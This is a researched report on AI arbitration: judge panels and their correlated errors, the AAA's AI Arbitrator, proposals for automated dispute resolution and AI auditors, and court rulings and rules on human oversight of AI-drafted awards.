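Using models from different families is the most common remedy, but its statistical benefit seems small. In Kohli's study, pairs from the same family had an error correlation only 0.047 higher than pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs all combined models from different families, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.60. A panel with only the best judge from each of the seven families had 1.9 effective votes, fewer than the full panel of nine judges. Mixing families is still worthwhile because it reduces self-preference and the chance that one vendor's tie to a party affects every vote.

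Mixing strong and weak models makes errors less correlated. Hossain and colleagues compared several panels on the same 400 pairs of chatbot answers:

| Panel | Average accuracy of members | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
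| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The panel of eleven had almost three times as many effective votes as the three leading models but was slightly less accurate. On 300 pairs about the safety of answers, where the leading models were right only 71% of the time, the eleven did better, by 71.3% to 68.0%. Weak models therefore seem most useful on questions that strong models often get wrong, though samples of this size are too small to establish a three-point difference. It would be sensible to use a weak evaluator to flag files for a person to read, but not to give it a vote.

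Evaluators built on different types of model may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a decision model called Jev. On 83 answers that Jev graded confidently but wrongly, the median verdict of three language models made the same mistake 82 times. Agreement this close may also mean that some of the reference grades were wrong.

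In Kohli's study, rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the possible answers or raising the temperature made little difference, leaving the panel of nine judges with about 2.2 effective votes. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced that number to 1.9. But all the judges got the same instructions each time, so the study did not test giving each judge a different role. An institution could tell one evaluator to look for the best case for the supplier and another to look for the best case for the buyer, which might bring out a minority reading even if it didn't change the vote.

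Giving evaluators different evidence should help more in theory, because it removes a shared cause of error. But an evaluator that sees only half the file will be less competent, and a party could fairly object that some of its judges never read its evidence. Giving every evaluator an additional source makes more sense. In the uptime dispute, the hosting company's log would probably help more than eight extra evaluators reading the same two logs. The institution could also have one evaluator interpret "down" before it sees how many minutes each interpretation would produce, so that the totals can't influence its choice.

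A human member may make different mistakes from the models. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the inference questions, though the estimate comes from pooled answers rather than from tracking individuals. Each of the nine models' votes counts as 2.18/9 = 0.24 of an independent vote. If a person who was as accurate as each model and made unrelated errors joined them, that person's vote should therefore get about four times the weight of a model's. If all ten votes counted equally, the person would change the result only when the models were almost evenly divided.

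The Thai study shows how an institution might remove a useful human member from a panel by mistake. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues replaced the strict examiner with Claude 4.6 Opus, agreement among the three panel members (alpha) rose from 0.36 to 0.72. Anyone who judged panels by their agreement would have chosen the second one, even though it had lost the strict reading. When the human member dissents, a second person should therefore read the file before the dissent is outvoted.

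Weighting votes by their measured correlation has worked poorly. Kohli found that weights based on accuracy raised the panel's score on the main test from 72.0% to 72.2%. Weights based on correlation closed about a fifth of the gap with independent judges on one dataset and did worse than a plain majority on another. Hossain and colleagues found that the best method depends on whether most judges share an error or only a small group does. When they used 100 labelled examples to choose a method for each of eight new datasets, they chose a plain majority every time.

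Estimating the weights also takes many reference verdicts. The effective number of votes stabilized after about 200 questions in Kohli's data, where the judges were wrong about a third of the time. Evaluators that are right 92% of the time would make only about 16 errors each on 200 files, too few to measure precisely how those errors overlap. When the institution tests a panel, it should also use the number of files as its sample size, not the number of votes. Ten evaluators reading 100 files produce 1,000 votes, and Hossain and colleagues found that treating such votes as independent made up to 28% of comparisons falsely appear statistically significant.

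Letting one model's warning override the others may be more practical than fine-tuning how much each model's vote counts. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) tried four ways of combining models that graded legal answers. The best result came from a three-model jury in which a "red" label from any one model prevailed and the majority decided all other cases. The jury also worked best when its models were trained differently, two with extra examples of incorrect statements and one without.

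For a $40,000 dispute, three evaluators from different families and with no ties to the parties would probably be enough, since six more would add only about half an effective vote at the correlation Kohli measured. A person should decide the file if the three disagree or if any of them reports that the clause has two reasonable readings. A person should also decide a random sample of the unanimous files without seeing the evaluators' verdicts, because a mistake shared by all three would otherwise go unnoticed.

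## AI arbitration in use and in proposals

The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator drafts awards, which a human arbitrator, rather than a second model, checks for mistakes and signs. According to the association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the service opened on 3 November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that need no live witnesses, and both parties must opt in (the ICDR is the association's international division). The association has since added commercial cases, so the supplier and the buyer in the uptime dispute could use it.

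### From filing to signed award

Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), which took effect on 18 February, a supplier with a claim against a buyer starts by filing a short account of the dispute, the sum it wants and a copy of the arbitration clause. It also pays $2,500, which covers the association's fees and the human arbitrator's pay. The buyer then has ten business days to accept AI-led arbitration. If it refuses, the association refunds the $2,500, and the case goes to ordinary arbitration if the contract provides for that. If it accepts, it pays nothing at this stage unless it brings its own claim, which costs another $2,500.

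The supplier then has ten business days to submit its case, the buyer has ten to answer, and the supplier has ten to reply. A buyer with a counterclaim gets ten more for a final reply on it. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the version in force at launch, did not include this final reply. The award is due five business days after the deadline for the parties' comments on the AI's summaries. Without extensions, the process takes at most nine weeks, or eleven with a counterclaim, plus the time for those comments.

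The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, which is the product's web page, and National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) describe the division of work in more detail:

| Stage | AI | Parties | Human arbitrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | Summarises claims, exhibits and legal authorities | Confirm or correct the summaries | Not yet appointed |
| Appointment | Prepares a conflict checklist and picks an arbitrator | Confirm the checklist, and may object to the arbitrator | Discloses any ties to the parties |
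| Case summary | Sets out the positions, the key issues and a timeline | Comment on the summary | Reads the summary and the comments |
| Analysis | Summarises the key issues, then analyses them | Do not see the analysis | Edits the issue summaries and comments on the analysis |
| Award | Drafts an award with brief reasons | See only the signed award | Approves, edits or rewrites the draft, then signs |

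The parties have their best chance to influence the AI when they comment on the case summary. If the summary's list of issues leaves out the pages that took forty seconds to load, the supplier can point this out before the analysis begins. But if the AI then interprets "down" to include slow pages and the arbitrator agrees, the supplier first learns of it from the signed award. The arbitrator can't correct a misreading of "down" at that stage, because only clerical, typographical and calculation errors, such as adding 190 and 26 to get 226, can still be corrected.

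Letting both parties comment on the draft would catch some of these mistakes. The comments could go to the human arbitrator rather than to the AI, which might abandon a correct draft too easily.

Neither the AI nor the arbitrator may consider anything outside the parties' submissions. The rules include no step for requesting more evidence, though they let the association or the arbitrator fill gaps in the procedure. The hosting company's log might settle many of the disputed minutes, but one of the parties would have to submit it. Lerner (2026), in *Arbitration*, reports that the association considers the tool "not suitable" for disputes with live witnesses or complex facts. A dispute with two contradictory server logs may already be almost too complex for it.

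The AI also picks the arbitrator who will review its draft. The association replaces the arbitrator if a party objects, but the rules do not specify how the AI chooses from the roster. Random selection among qualified arbitrators would be safest, because a system that selected arbitrators for speed would probably also select those who change little of the draft.

### How much the human decides

The rules require both parties to consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision", while the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Rules, Forms, and Fees* says that the AI "does not make case decisions on its own". These descriptions are compatible, because nothing binds the parties until the arbitrator signs. But the parties' protection depends on whether the arbitrator works out an answer independently or only checks that the draft looks reasonable. Omer Er, a lawyer interviewed in *International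 Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Mealey's International Arbitration Report), points out that the arbitrator's task shifts from deciding the case afresh to assessing the AI's reasoning.

Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* criticises the association for not publishing firm guidance on how deeply the arbitrator must review the submissions and the draft. The 2026 rules set no minimum level of review, such as reading every exhibit. They added the words "revising as needed" to the description of the arbitrator's job, but the launch version already allowed the arbitrator to rewrite any part of the draft.

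The fee also limits how much time the arbitrator can spend. If an arbitrator charged $400 an hour, the whole $2,500 would pay for just over six hours, and part of the fee goes to the association. That may be plenty for a dispute over an unpaid invoice, but it is very little for reviewing three briefs and a month of server logs from two monitoring systems.

The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* says the human arbitrator is responsible for finding and correcting the AI's errors. But under the rules, neither the arbitrator nor the association is liable for anything they do or fail to do. Arbitrators commonly have this protection in ordinary cases too. A party that loses because the arbitrator missed an error can ask a court to set the award aside, but cannot recover its loss from the arbitrator or the association.

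### Training and expansion

The association trained the AI on more than 1,500 of its past construction awards, then refined it with expert-labelled examples. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* reports that the association developed the tool with QuantumBlack, the AI division of the consultancy McKinsey. Past awards contain arbitrators' reasoning about real disputes, which general legal texts may not. But Er warns that an AI trained on past awards could repeat their biases and overlook new arguments.

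The move into other industries makes the choice of training data more important. As late as 10 March 2026, the American Arbitration Association's *AAA Wins Legalweek Leaders in Tech Law Award for the AI Arbitrator* (2026) described the service as available only for construction. The product page now includes commercial cases but does not state whether the AI was trained on commercial awards. Construction awards are probably very useful training data for disputes about withheld payments and missed deadlines, but of little use for deciding whether a slow web page counts as "down".

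The American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a second product, the Resolution Simulator, on 4 March. According to Lerner, it would become available in June. The simulator uses the same reasoning as the AI Arbitrator to give one party a non-binding simulated decision. The supplier could use it to decide whether to file a claim or what settlement to accept. The association's announcement mentions only construction disputes, while LawNext's *American Arbitration Association Launches Resolution Simulator, Expanding Its AI Arbitrator Tool* (2026) says it also covers commercial disputes.

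The American Arbitration Association's *Resolution Simulator Overview* explains that one party submits the materials for both sides. The supplier does not know everything the buyer will say about the gap in its log, and is unlikely to write the buyer's brief as well as the buyer's own lawyer would. Because better advocacy changed many verdicts in Suttle and Lillis's experiment, a simulation with a weak brief for the buyer will probably make the supplier too optimistic. Having a different lawyer prepare the buyer's brief would reduce this problem.

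Lerner suggests that parties use the simulator to test their documents before a real case. If the simulator and the AI arbitrator respond alike, the supplier could keep redrafting its brief until it won in simulation. A buyer whose simulations went badly could refuse AI arbitration and insist on ordinary arbitration. A party that doesn't use the simulator would then be at a disadvantage in drafting its brief and in deciding whether to opt in.

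Under the rules, parties who want a trial run with real arguments from both sides can also agree at the start that the award in an AI-led case will be only advisory. Neither party may then cite the award as evidence in later proceedings.

### What supports the claimed savings

The association claims that the AI Arbitrator resolves cases 20–25% faster than ordinary arbitration and costs at least 35% less. It published these figures on 13 October 2025, three weeks before the service opened, so they cannot have come from cases filed after the launch. It attributed them to "early testing" at the time, but the product page now presents the same figures as "early results from the AI Arbitrator". The association does not report there how many cases the current figures cover or how it chose the comparison cases.

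The page also lists cost savings of 35–45% for "commercial and construction cases", but its more detailed explanation attributes the results only to construction disputes. It gives no evidence of similar savings in commercial cases.

The association does not specify which costs fell. If the percentage refers to the $2,500 filing cost, the ordinary price would be about $3,850 to $4,550, and the saving of roughly $1,350 to $2,050 would matter in a dispute over $10,000. But the parties still have to gather evidence and write up to four submissions, and a lawyer could easily charge more than the saving for a single submission.

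The rules, the launch announcement and the product page don't report how many cases have been completed, how often the AI makes errors or how often arbitrators change its drafts, and they cite no outside evaluation. In its video series about the *AI Arbitrator*, the American Arbitration Association says that it evaluates the system's reliability and looks for bias. The series also describes how feedback from arbitrators in a pilot improved the way the system identifies claims, evaluates evidence and explains its analysis, but this feedback doesn't show how often the drafts are right.

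The association could easily count how often arbitrators change a draft, because it has both the draft and the signed award in every case. The count should separate changes of wording from changes to the winner or the sum. But a low figure would be hard to interpret. If arbitrators changed the winner in only 2 of 100 cases, the drafts might have been excellent, or the arbitrators might have missed mistakes.

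Forethought proposes a better test, in which an automated system decides real disputes alongside ordinary arbitration and only the human decision counts. The AI's verdict could be withheld from the arbitrators so that it doesn't influence theirs. The parties would still pay for and receive an ordinary arbitration, so the main extra cost would be running the AI.

### Arbitration without a human

The startup Fortuna Arbitration launched a product called Arbitrus in February 2025. According to LawNext's *Is Arbitrus.ai the First True AI Judge?* (2025), the company claims that Arbitrus can fully replace human arbitrators, reduce the cost of a case from an average of $100,000 to $10,000, and decide it within 72 hours.

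The evidence for the service's accuracy comes from its developers, who tested it on 100 hypothetical scenarios, according to LawNext's *Legal Tech Startup to Launch AI-Powered Arbitration Service* (2025). Gandall and colleagues report no hallucinations, no incomplete responses and two ungrounded sources. These checks are useful, but an award can address every issue, cite only real cases and still find for the wrong party. The sample is also small. If 3% of awards contained a hallucination, a sample of 100 would still contain none about 5% of the time.

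AI arbitration without a human could spread most widely where one side has little choice. In *Forced Robot Arbitration*, Horton (2024) mentions that some countries have begun allowing AI systems to resolve small claims, but argues that AI adjudication is more likely to spread in the United States through forced arbitration, which a company requires in its standard contract, for example with customers. The association's opt-in protects against this because the respondent can decline AI arbitration after the claim arrives. A private provider might not offer that choice, and a customer who wants a phone contract is unlikely to negotiate over who judges disputes.

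### A record of what software agents agreed

An evaluator can't decide whether someone kept a contract without the contract's terms. These may be harder to establish when AI agents buy from each other with no person reading the terms. On 24 June 2026, the American Arbitration Association (AAA), the company Integra Ledger and other organisations launched the Legal Context Protocol, an open standard for recording those terms. *AAA and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (Cejvan, 2026) reproduces the announcement, which cites a projection by the research firm Gartner that AI agents will handle $15 trillion of spending between businesses by 2028.

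The protocol calculates a short code, called a cryptographic hash, from the text of the terms and attaches it to the payment. Changing even one character of the text almost certainly produces a different hash. Suppose the buyer's agent rents servers on terms that promise 99.5% uptime. If the seller later produces a version that promises 99.0%, its hash will not match the one attached to the payment. Someone still has to keep a copy of the original terms, because nobody can reconstruct the text from its hash.

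The American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* says that the protocol does not solve hallucinations, other model mistakes or questions about an agent's authority. If the buyer argues that its agent had no permission to rent the servers, or the parties disagree about what "uptime" means, someone still has to decide. National Law Review's *AAA Launches AI Ambassador Program as Dispute Resolution Enters the Agentic Era* explains that the protocol does let the parties record which law applies and how they would prefer to resolve disputes. An agent could therefore commit its owner to a particular kind of arbitration, which makes the limits on its authority more important.

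### Forethought's proposal for cheap arbitration

Forethought imagines a service that integrates with contracts and online marketplaces and settles most disputes without a human. People would be involved only in paid appeals and in checks of a sample of cases, whereas the association has a person sign every award.

Before any dispute, an AI extracts the main terms of the contract, and the parties confirm that it has interpreted them correctly. It can also suggest clearer wording and flag terms that a court might not enforce. In the uptime dispute, this step might have prevented the argument over slow pages, because the AI could have flagged that the contract didn't specify whether a page that takes forty seconds to load counts as "down". The service should also let parties record that they have left a term open on purpose, so that they don't have to choose a meaning or lose the deal.

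If a dispute arises, the service collects documents, messages and transaction logs from the platforms it connects to, then interviews both parties and accepts further evidence. It could obtain the hosting company's log this way without relying on either party to submit it. But the supplier could still control some of the sources, and collecting a false log directly would not correct it.

The AI then considers the case from several viewpoints, including each party's, legal precedent and common-sense morality. Where reasonable viewpoints conflict, it simulates a debate between them. It decides what would be fairest overall and explains its reasons in detail, citing precedent and, where useful, describing how different facts would have changed the result.

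The debate step may add little. Debate did not reliably help the AI judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment, and simulated advocates would not know what the real parties know. The instruction to find the fairest result could also lead the AI to set aside the contract's rules, as models did in Katz and Zamir's experiments. Two companies that agreed on a fixed number should be able to tell the service to apply it.

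Forethought suggests that the verdict could take effect automatically. The buyer might pay the $40,000 into escrow, an account that a neutral party controls, and the service would release the money to whoever wins. This would save the supplier from chasing a buyer that ignores the verdict. Mistaken verdicts would also take effect immediately, so the service should probably hold the money until the appeal period ends.

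The service would also add a small penalty for evidence it finds very likely to be false and for other attempts to manipulate the outcome. Even with an accurate detector, it could penalize many honest parties. Suppose 1% of 10,000 files contain a forgery, and the detector catches 90% of forgeries but wrongly flags 2% of honest files. It would correctly flag 90 files and wrongly flag 198, so about 69% of the penalties would fall on honest parties. A person should check each accusation of fraud before the service charges a penalty.

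Either party could pay a small fee to submit more evidence and have an automated system reconsider the case in more depth. A larger fee would bring in human auditors, and the parties could ultimately go to court. If a first appeal cost $50, a party that had lost $40,000 would have reason to appeal whenever it saw more than a one in 800 chance of getting the money back, so almost every loser would appeal. A $2,000 fee would raise that threshold to one in 20, which would discourage hopeless appeals but could also prevent a small firm from challenging a mistake. An automated appeal should use a different model, though the second model may share the first one's errors.

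Forethought believes language models can already do basic versions of every step up to the reasoned verdict, but names three technical obstacles to relying on them. Models may lack the judgement for high-stakes cases, they can't yet handle conflicting digital evidence about real-world events, and nobody can verify their neutrality to the level the full proposal requires. People would also need to trust the service before accepting its verdicts for meaningful sums, and courts would have to enforce those verdicts unless the contract enforced itself, for instance through escrow. Forethought thinks it may already be possible to write contracts that courts would uphold, but expects parties to be wary until someone has tested them.

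The organisation therefore recommends starting with small or purely digital disputes. A disagreement over whether someone delivered a file on an online platform would be a good candidate because the platform has its own record of the upload. Other starting points include informal disputes and disagreements within a single organisation.

### Agreements between AI companies or states

Some agreements are hard to make because neither side can check whether the other is complying without seeing its secrets. Forethought proposes an AI auditor for these cases, which both sides would hire together. They agree on the questions it will answer, and it examines one side's confidential data and requests anything that seems to be missing. Both sides then receive its conclusions and an assessment of whether it had adequate access to the data and whether anyone tried to mislead it. The auditor's operator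 deletes the data afterwards.

Forethought mentions international agreements as a use for AI arbitration, because the difficulty of monitoring compliance often prevents them. It also argues that competition pushes AI developers to move as fast as possible, and that better ways to coordinate would make it easier for them to choose caution. Suppose two AI companies agree not to train a model above a certain size until it has passed a safety test. Each could let an AI auditor read its computing records without showing them to its rival. It would be essential to assess which records the auditor could access, because a report of "no violation" means little if the auditor saw the records of only nine data centres out of ten.

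Some duties would be easier to check than others, as in a commercial contract. An auditor could check the size limit, which is a rule, by comparing it with a number in the records. A promise to test each model "adequately" is a standard, and two companies that disagree about safety would probably disagree about whether the auditor had applied it correctly.

Legal independence could be hard to achieve as well. If only a few companies can build a capable auditor, it may come from one of the parties or from a competitor, and a state may not trust an auditor built in a rival country. Forethought suggests working on ways to show both parties exactly what code is running on a computer in the room with them. This would confirm that nobody had replaced the auditor with another program, but the parties would still need to check that its judgements were fair by testing it on cases where they already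 knew the answer.

A party could also cheat by giving the auditor convincing false records. Forethought recommends building prototypes that try to detect whether their environment is real or counterfeit, and measuring how often they succeed. It also imagines that robot inspectors might eventually visit offices and interview employees, which would make it harder to cheat with false records alone.

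Forethought considers this kind of monitoring harder than most of its other proposals because the most useful versions need very high reliability. If an auditor checked compliance every week and wrongly reported a violation 1% of the time, with independent errors, it would have about a 41% chance of making at least one false accusation in a year. A false accusation might cost one party $40,000 in a commercial dispute, or end an agreement between states. Forethought therefore suggests starting with legal and financial audits and supply-chain checks, such as whether a company's products are ethically sourced.

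Because it works in secret, the same auditor could also help AI companies enforce an agreement against everyone else's interests. Two developers could use it to check that neither had lowered its prices, without leaving records that a regulator could easily find. Forethought acknowledges that confidential tools could support price-fixing, crime or even a coup, and says their effect will depend heavily on design details.

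In all these proposals, AI systems act for people, companies or states. Forethought does not propose agreements in which people promise to compensate an AI system itself for verified compliance.

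## What courts and rules require of the human decision-maker

A human arbitrator signs every award in the American Arbitration Association's AI-led cases, but a signature alone doesn't show that the arbitrator made the decision. On 22 April 2026, a court in Quebec set aside an award after finding that the arbitrator had handed his decision to AI. According to *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, a Wolters Kluwer commentary on the case, no state court seems to have previously annulled an award written by AI.

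### An award based on cases that did not exist

The ruling is the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). Centre de Santé Osman houses adults under contract to a Montreal public health authority that is now part of Santé Québec. Osman signed two agreements in August 2019 but did not take in its first resident until July 2022. It said it had places available during that time and claimed about C$1,225,000 for the whole period.

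The authority refused to pay, and on 3 November 2021 it told Osman that its position was final. The contract gave Osman, or the association that represents such centres (ARIHQ), 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement. The association sent one on 1 August 2024, which the authority considered about two and a half years late.

The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, came from a list of ten names attached to the contract. He heard half a day of argument about the deadline and dismissed the claim on 8 August 2025, without deciding whether the authority owed anything.

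In his reasons, Jeanniot cited an article by a legal scholar, three court decisions and an arbitral award, none of which existed. The reference numbers of the three court decisions belonged to unrelated cases. A real labour decision had a number similar to the one he gave for the arbitral award, but it concerned a deadline in Quebec's Labour Code, whereas he had cited the award as an example of a deadline in a contract. His own reasoning relied on no other authorities.

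### The argument that failed and the one that succeeded

Osman and the association first argued that the award was contrary to public policy because the 90-day deadline was invalid. Quebec law gives people three years to sue for breach of contract and doesn't let them agree on a different period. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this argument. A court reviewing an award may not reconsider the merits, so an award stands even if it contains a mistake about a mandatory law, unless the result itself conflicts with fundamental principles. He also found that the clause required notice before anyone could bring a claim and did not shorten the three-year period. Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a 120-day notice requirement in a construction case.

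They also argued that Jeanniot had broken the agreed procedure by delegating part of his decision to AI. The authority replied that the use of AI is not on the law's short list of reasons for setting aside an award. Sheehan agreed, but held that delegating the decision was a serious departure from the agreed procedure, which is on the list. Parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's decision. Writing the reasons is part of deciding, since people often discover that a first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations secret, so that the award reflects only their own opinion.

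The authority also objected that no expert had shown that Jeanniot used AI. Sheehan answered that a civil court needs only proof on the balance of probabilities. Because every legal authority cited in support of the reasoning was fictitious, he concluded that Jeanniot had delegated his power to decide and failed to check the result. Sheehan therefore annulled the award and gave the two sides 60 days to agree on a replacement for Jeanniot.

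Osman had won another hearing but not the money. The new arbitrator could dismiss the claim for the same reason and cite the real Court of Appeal decision in support. The published commentaries on the case mention no appeal, though that doesn't rule one out.

Sheehan concluded that the breach had probably affected the outcome significantly, because a party could reasonably believe that a closer check of the cases would have made Jeanniot reconsider. The Wolters Kluwer commentary goes further and describes a direct causal link between the false authorities and the outcome. Both conclusions are open to doubt, since a genuine authority supported the same outcome. The commentary also explains that some courts elsewhere require the losing party to show that the outcome would have been different without the irregularity. Osman might have lost under that test, although another arbitrator had reached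 the opposite conclusion in a similar dispute.

The citations are also weak evidence that AI made the decision. They show that nobody checked the authorities, but Jeanniot could have decided first and used AI only to find support. A reader comment under his name on Droit-inc's *Hallucinations juridiques* (2026), a legal news report, gives roughly that account. The commenter says he wrote the whole award alone, then added references that someone had offered him, without formally checking them. Nobody has verified that Jeanniot wrote the comment, and it doesn't say whether the references came from AI. The commenter adds that a duty of reserve prevented him from correcting the record, so the court decided without this account.

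### What an arbitrator may still delegate

Sheehan, of the Quebec Superior Court, accepted that arbitrators may use research assistants, clerks and translators, and may consult colleagues, provided that they remain responsible for the reasons. He also saw nothing inherently wrong with a reliable AI tool, and noted that lawyers already use AI for tasks such as summarising documents, legal research and improving the wording of a text. An award could survive a false citation if the use of AI was minimal or concerned a minor issue. *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award*, a commentary by the law firm BLG, summarises the standard as allowing assistance but not delegation.

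The authority had cited two Canadian immigration cases in which courts upheld decisions that officers made using software called Chinook. Sheehan found that these cases did not help the authority, because the evidence in both showed that an officer had made the decision. According to the immigration department, Chinook is an Excel-based tool that displays an applicant's information and does not use AI to make decisions.

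The ruling's account of AI is partly out of date. It describes computer programs as following a fixed logic to a predetermined result, which would make them unfit for decisions that require discretion. Language models often have the opposite fault, since their verdicts can change between runs or when one line of the prompt changes. But the rule against delegation doesn't depend on this account of AI, and would apply equally if Jeanniot had asked an excellent human lawyer to decide for him.

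It's less clear how the ruling would apply to the association's AI Arbitrator. Sheehan compared what the parties had agreed with what the arbitrator did, and Osman had never agreed to an AI draft. Parties who opt in to AI-led arbitration have agreed to one, so the draft follows their procedure. But they have also agreed to human review of the draft, so an arbitrator who signed without reading the file would depart from that agreement.

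### Detecting reliance on AI when the citations are real

Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could tell that an arbitrator had relied too much on AI without an obvious sign such as a false citation. The question will matter more if newer tools invent fewer cases. If the arbitrator in the uptime dispute accepted an AI draft after ten minutes, and the draft cited only real cases and real lines of the logs, the award would look the same as one that took a week of thought.

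An American case shows how weak the other signs can be. John LaPaglia, who bought computer games from Valve's online store, lost an arbitration against the company over its alleged monopoly and a defective game. His lawyer's *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award* (Morrow, 2025) asked a federal court in California to cancel the award, arguing that the arbitrator had combined the case with 22 others without consent, refused to admit an important expert report, and outsourced his role to AI.

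The petition gives four signs that AI wrote the award:

- The arbitrator issued 29 pages only 15 days after the final brief, over Christmas, following a ten-day hearing with a 2,000-page transcript. He had a trip to the Galápagos planned.
- He told the parties that he had used ChatGPT to write an article about an aviation club.
- The award contains claims about the games industry that have no citation and, according to the petition, no basis in the record.
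- When a law clerk asked ChatGPT about one paragraph of the award, it answered that the awkward and repetitive wording suggested AI.

The first two pieces of evidence show only that the arbitrator had a motive and knew how to use the tool. Someone working full time could write two pages a day without AI. ChatGPT's opinion is very weak evidence, because people also write awkwardly. The claims from outside the record are the best evidence of the four, but the arbitrator could have remembered them or found them on a website. That might be improper, but it would not show that AI had decided the case.

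The court never examined any of this because it dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction on 9 December 2025 (Law360, *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation*, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) explains that the case raised no question of federal law and fell short of the $75,000 minimum that federal courts require for most disputes between citizens of different states. A $40,000 dispute like the one over uptime would also fall below that minimum, so the loser would probably have to try a state court.

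A challenge to an award might fail even in the right court. The Federal Arbitration Act, the US law on enforcing arbitration agreements and awards, lets courts cancel an award only for a few reasons, such as bias, misconduct or an arbitrator exceeding their powers. David Horton, a law professor, told Bloomberg Government that he doubts a single hallucinated citation would be enough. Quebec's list of grounds is also short, but the award in the case there cited no genuine authority at all.

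The arbitrator's prompts, successive drafts and editing history would be better evidence, because they could show whether he had reached a view before the AI gave one and what he changed afterwards. But they also record his deliberations, which he has to keep secret. The confidentiality that Sheehan relied on to forbid delegation therefore makes delegation hard to prove. LexisNexis' *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026) recommends that institutions adopt rules on disclosing AI use and keeping records of it. An institution could hold those records under seal and release them only if a court asked. This would work best for tools that the institution supplies, since an arbitrator who privately uses a chatbot could leave it out of the record.

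### Stricter rules for judges

Courts have been more cautious about their own judges. In February 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit commented on a district judge who had told the *Wall Street Journal* how he used AI in a case about Texas election law. The appeal judges were unsure whether he meant the case before them, *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*. They repeated a senator's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment" and added that the public must not get the impression that judges outsource their judgement to it. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy quotes the passage in *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI*.

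This remark was not a finding that the judge had done anything wrong, but it sets a different test from the one in Quebec. A judge could decide every point himself and still give the public the wrong impression by talking about AI. Appearances matter more for judges because their authority comes from the state and the parties did not choose them.

Quebec's courts issued joint guidelines for judges in September 2026. The Canadian Press' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026) reports that judges may use generative AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, to do some administrative work, and to find information in specified sources. They may not use it for legal reasoning, analysing facts, assessing evidence or credibility, deciding the outcome, or drafting those parts of a judgment. They must independently verify whatever it produces,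 can't blame the tool for an error, and should not use it when in doubt.

Under these guidelines, a Quebec judge could not use AI for most of what the AI Arbitrator does. Even using AI to list the key issues might break them, because choosing which facts are relevant is part of the analysis. The guidelines don't apply to arbitrators, but a Quebec court may well have them in mind the next time it reviews an AI-assisted award.

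### What arbitral bodies and the EU require

Several arbitral bodies have published guidelines on AI. Mondaq's *Delegation Of Decision-Making Powers To AI In Arbitration* compares five of them and finds that they agree most clearly on non-delegation, though their wording differs:

- The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators writes that arbitrators "should not relinquish their decision-making powers to AI".
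- The American Arbitration Association and its international division encourage the use of AI but forbid arbitrators to delegate their reasoned judgement.
- The Vienna International Arbitral Centre requires them to keep full authority over the decision-making process.
- The SCC Arbitration Institute in Stockholm prohibits them from delegating the decision.
- The Silicon Valley Arbitration & Mediation Center forbids them to delegate "any part of their personal mandate".

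The last version could be much stricter than the others. An arbitrator who reads only a model's summary of a month of server logs keeps the power to decide, but has arguably delegated the examination of the evidence.

According to Bloomberg Government, the American Arbitration Association's guidance also requires arbitrators to tell the parties which AI tools they use and to verify the output against trusted sources. Disclosure gives the parties a chance to object before the award, but it doesn't show how much the arbitrator relied on the tool. An arbitrator who copied all of the AI's analysis and one who rejected half of it could both truthfully disclose that they used AI "to analyse the submissions".

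These guidelines are not laws, although parties and institutions can make them part of a particular arbitration. The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, classifies AI systems as high-risk if courts use them to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to the facts. It treats similar uses in alternative dispute resolution the same way, but the preamble limits this to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties, as a binding award does. A system that analyses a contract dispute and drafts the award would therefore probably be high-risk, but one that only corrects the wording of an award the arbitrator has written would probably be exempt.

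The Act requires the provider to design the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, and ignore, override or stop it. That person should also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. Anyone who uses the system professionally must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The preamble adds that a human must make the final decision, but a preamble only guides how courts read the articles. The EU has delayed the duties for this category of system until 2 December 2027.

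The AI Act requires that the reviewer be able to change the result, while the Quebec ruling requires that the result come from the reviewer's own judgement. For example, if a system counts slow pages as downtime, the Act requires that the arbitrator be able to notice this and overrule it. The Quebec ruling also requires the arbitrator to form a view of what "down" means.

| Rule | Who has to follow it | What it requires of the person |
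|---|---|---|
| Quebec ruling on arbitration | The parties to that case, though it may influence other courts | Make the decision and take responsibility for the reasons |
| Quebec courts' guidelines | Judges in Quebec | Analyse the facts, weigh the evidence, decide, write the reasons and verify any AI output |
| American Arbitration Association's guidance | Arbitrators in its cases | Exercise independent judgement, verify the output and disclose the tools |
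| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Providers and professional users of high-risk systems | Understand the system's limits and be able to override it |

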